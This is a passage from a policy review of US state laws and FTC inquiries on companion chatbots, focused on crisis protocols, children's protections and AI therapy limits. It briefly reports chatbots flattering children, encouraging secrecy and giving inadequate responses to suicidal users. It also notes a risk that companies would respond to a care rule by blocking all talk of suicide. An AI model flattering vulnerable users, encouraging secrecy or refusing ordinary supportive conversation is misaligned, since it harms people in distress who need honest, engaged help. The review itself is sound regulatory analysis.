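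New York's definition of an AI companion could also encourage companies to avoid the law by removing unprompted questions about feelings, which are the questions distressed users most need. The definition lists three features joined by "and", so on a literal reading a chatbot that never asks such questions isn't an AI companion, and its maker doesn't have to provide a crisis protocol. Courts don't have to read the definition so narrowly, but a company could argue that they should.

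California's law has a different problem. Companies must report their protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions". A cautious lawyer could take this to mean that the chatbot should stop talking about suicide as soon as the subject comes up, but clinicians recommend asking about it directly. California could solve this by clarifying that the rule targets harmful content and allows careful questions.

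The annual count of referrals will also be hard to interpret. It rises if a company gains users, or if its detector becomes more sensitive or raises more false alarms. Without the number of conversations and an estimate of missed cases, nobody can tell whether a high count reflects better detection.

### Newer state laws

Other states soon followed. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws passed by September 2026. Hawaii's is already in force, and nine more will take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to refer users to help if they express suicidal thoughts. Five, including Colorado's and Connecticut's, apply more broadly, to any chatbot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for business and other narrow uses.

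Oregon's law most closely matches the evidence on crisis responses. It requires companies to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what the chatbot does when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. Nepal and colleagues found that chatbots differ enormously in how they respond in that situation.

California has already passed a second law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. Brinsa (2026), in *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable*, writes that it takes its name from Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025. Eichen and Leong explain that it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that most of its duties start that July. Companies must determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Those that admit children must also:

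- assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot
- notify a linked parent, or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line, if there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm
- turn off lasting memory and push notifications by default
- submit to independent audits.

Turning off memory protects children from many of the errors that saved notes cause. It could also stop a chatbot from recalling a teenager's suicide attempt, unless regulators treat a separate safety record differently from other saved notes.

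New York added its own law for under-18s in October 2026. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that from 1 January the law will ban companion chatbots from flattering children, encouraging secrecy or suggesting that they have real emotions, among other things. These rules directly address sycophancy and attachment, which notices and phone numbers do little to prevent. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection and AI governance, warned that several terms are broad or undefined. It will be hard to distinguish flattery from encouragement.

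A separate group of laws limits AI therapy. Tobey and colleagues count at least eight, starting with those of Nevada, Utah and Illinois. Illinois allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative and supporting work, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or conduct therapy with clients. A purpose-built tool advertised as a therapist could therefore break the law, while a general assistant that isn't called one could discuss the same problems. Such laws rightly stop companies from marketing software as a licensed therapist, but they don't cover the products most people use for support.

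Counts of state laws on these chatbots vary. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a page published by the maker of a mental health app, lists eighteen laws in sixteen states, including six laws about therapy. The list excludes any law Moen couldn't read in an official source. More laws are likely, since Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states this year. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for a think tank, argues that a patchwork of state rules would complicate compliance without protecting children much. However, differences between states would let researchers compare what different rules achieve.

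### The federal inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began studying companion chatbots in September 2025. The FTC (2025) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm to children before and after release. It also asked how they make money from engagement and what they do with personal information from conversations. The agency used its power to conduct broad studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, so the orders are not accusations of lawbreaking.

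As of June 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had not yet published the report on its study of the chatbot industry. Miller and Swift (2026) quote the agency's chairman as saying he expects the report to inform new laws and the FTC's own enforcement (*US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*). The report could be valuable because companies hold most of the data on how often their chatbots fail.

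A second FTC investigation is about possible consumer protection violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency opened it in the summer of 2026 and demanded documents from both companies that October. The request reportedly covers safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, so it is much broader than emotional support. Eight states also sued OpenAI that month, alleging that ChatGPT harmed children and deceived adults. No court has ruled on those claims.

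### Compliance and safety

A chatbot can respond badly even if its company follows the early laws by publishing a protocol, reminding users every three hours that they are talking to software and sending a crisis number whenever someone mentions suicide. Sophie Rottenberg's chatbot gave her the 988 number, and most of the incomplete replies in DistressBench encouraged contact with someone. Brinsa makes the same criticism of companies' published safety policies, which never described what a chatbot did in a private conversation with a teenager.

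Supporters of simple rules can reply that early rules have to be easy to enforce. Anyone with a test account can check whether a notice appears after three hours. Enforcing a rule that chatbots must respond with appropriate care would require expert witnesses in every case, and companies might respond to such a rule by refusing to discuss suicide at all. Gluck's doubts about New York's new law show how quickly this problem arises. Simple rules can also catch the worst products, since the companion chatbots tested in MIRROR-Eval seldom gave any referral, even to users with a suicide plan.

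Both arguments are right about the first laws, but the second gets weaker as tests improve. A regulator could keep the simple rules and also require companies to publish the results of an independent multi-turn test of the finished product, the number of conversations tested, and evidence that the graders were accurate. Compliance would be easy to check, and people would learn something about how the chatbot behaves.

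According to the legislature's summary, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), Adam's Law requires risk assessments to include the results of any evaluations of each harm the law covers, and auditors must certify their findings under penalty of perjury. But the summary doesn't specify a standard test. Audit reports that go to the attorney general also stay confidential, so a company could pass its audit without parents or researchers learning how its chatbot answered a child in danger.
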